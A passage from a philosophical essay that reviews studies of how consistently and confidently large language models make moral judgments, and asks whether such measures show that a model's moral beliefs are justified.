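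Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear cases, in part because they were sensitive to the wording. Others had definite preferences in ambiguous cases, and the commercial models tended to agree with each other, especially GPT-4, two early versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether these models agreed because they picked up on something true or because their developers trained them in similar ways.

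These probabilities also have a problem as measures of strength, because they come from choices. A model to which one action seems slightly better may choose it every time, just as someone guessing the flips of a coin biased towards heads should always guess heads. An even split is ambiguous. It might seem very strongly that one should end the mother's pain, and just as strongly that one should not help to kill her, or neither claim might seem strongly true. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases, but a phenomenal conservative would describe the first as a conflict between two well-supported claims and the second as a lack of evidence.

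*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) later applied the same entropy measure to newer models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3) and found them generally consistent, with o3 the most variable. The prompts required a clear stance, and the measure used only six answers per scenario. A model that chose an action 90% of the time would give six matching answers about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so this test would often miss moderate uncertainty.

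In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), eight models answered moral questions on a seven-point scale. The probability of a model's most common answer was about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek-V3.2's most common answers were at the ends of the scale more often than any other model's, while Claude's were spread evenly across all seven points. So these two models rank in opposite orders on two possible measures of strength: how extreme a judgment is and how reliably the model repeats it. A model that gives the middle answer 98% of the time is very consistent, but the claim may hardly seem true to it.

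Without an answer key, one can still check whether a judgment survives changes to the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more a model's verdicts on an unchanged scenario varied, the more likely they were to flip when the scenario was changed. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. This resembles Wright's finding that people are less confident in their unstable intuitions. But some of the correlation may be automatic, since a verdict that varies when nothing has changed will also tend to vary when something has.

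Studies also differ greatly in how undecided models appear. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing who should receive a transplant expressed indecision much less often than people, and the study warns that this may convey too much confidence. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models facing dilemmas from the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should save, passed the decision to a human 68% to 100% of the time. The study interprets this as recognition that the dilemmas are uncertain, but a general habit of leaving ethical decisions to people would produce the same result. For most models, the rates also varied too little between dilemmas to show which ones seemed harder to them.

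Human agreement could serve as an answer key for the clear cases, as it did for Scherrer and colleagues. But people disagree about the ambiguous cases, and even where they agree, a model that matches them may share a false judgment. A reliabilist therefore can't use calibration to say how well justified a model's moral beliefs are. A phenomenal conservative doesn't need an answer key to say that a strong moral seeming justifies a belief, but does need evidence that the model has such a seeming, and a consistent choice is weak evidence of that.
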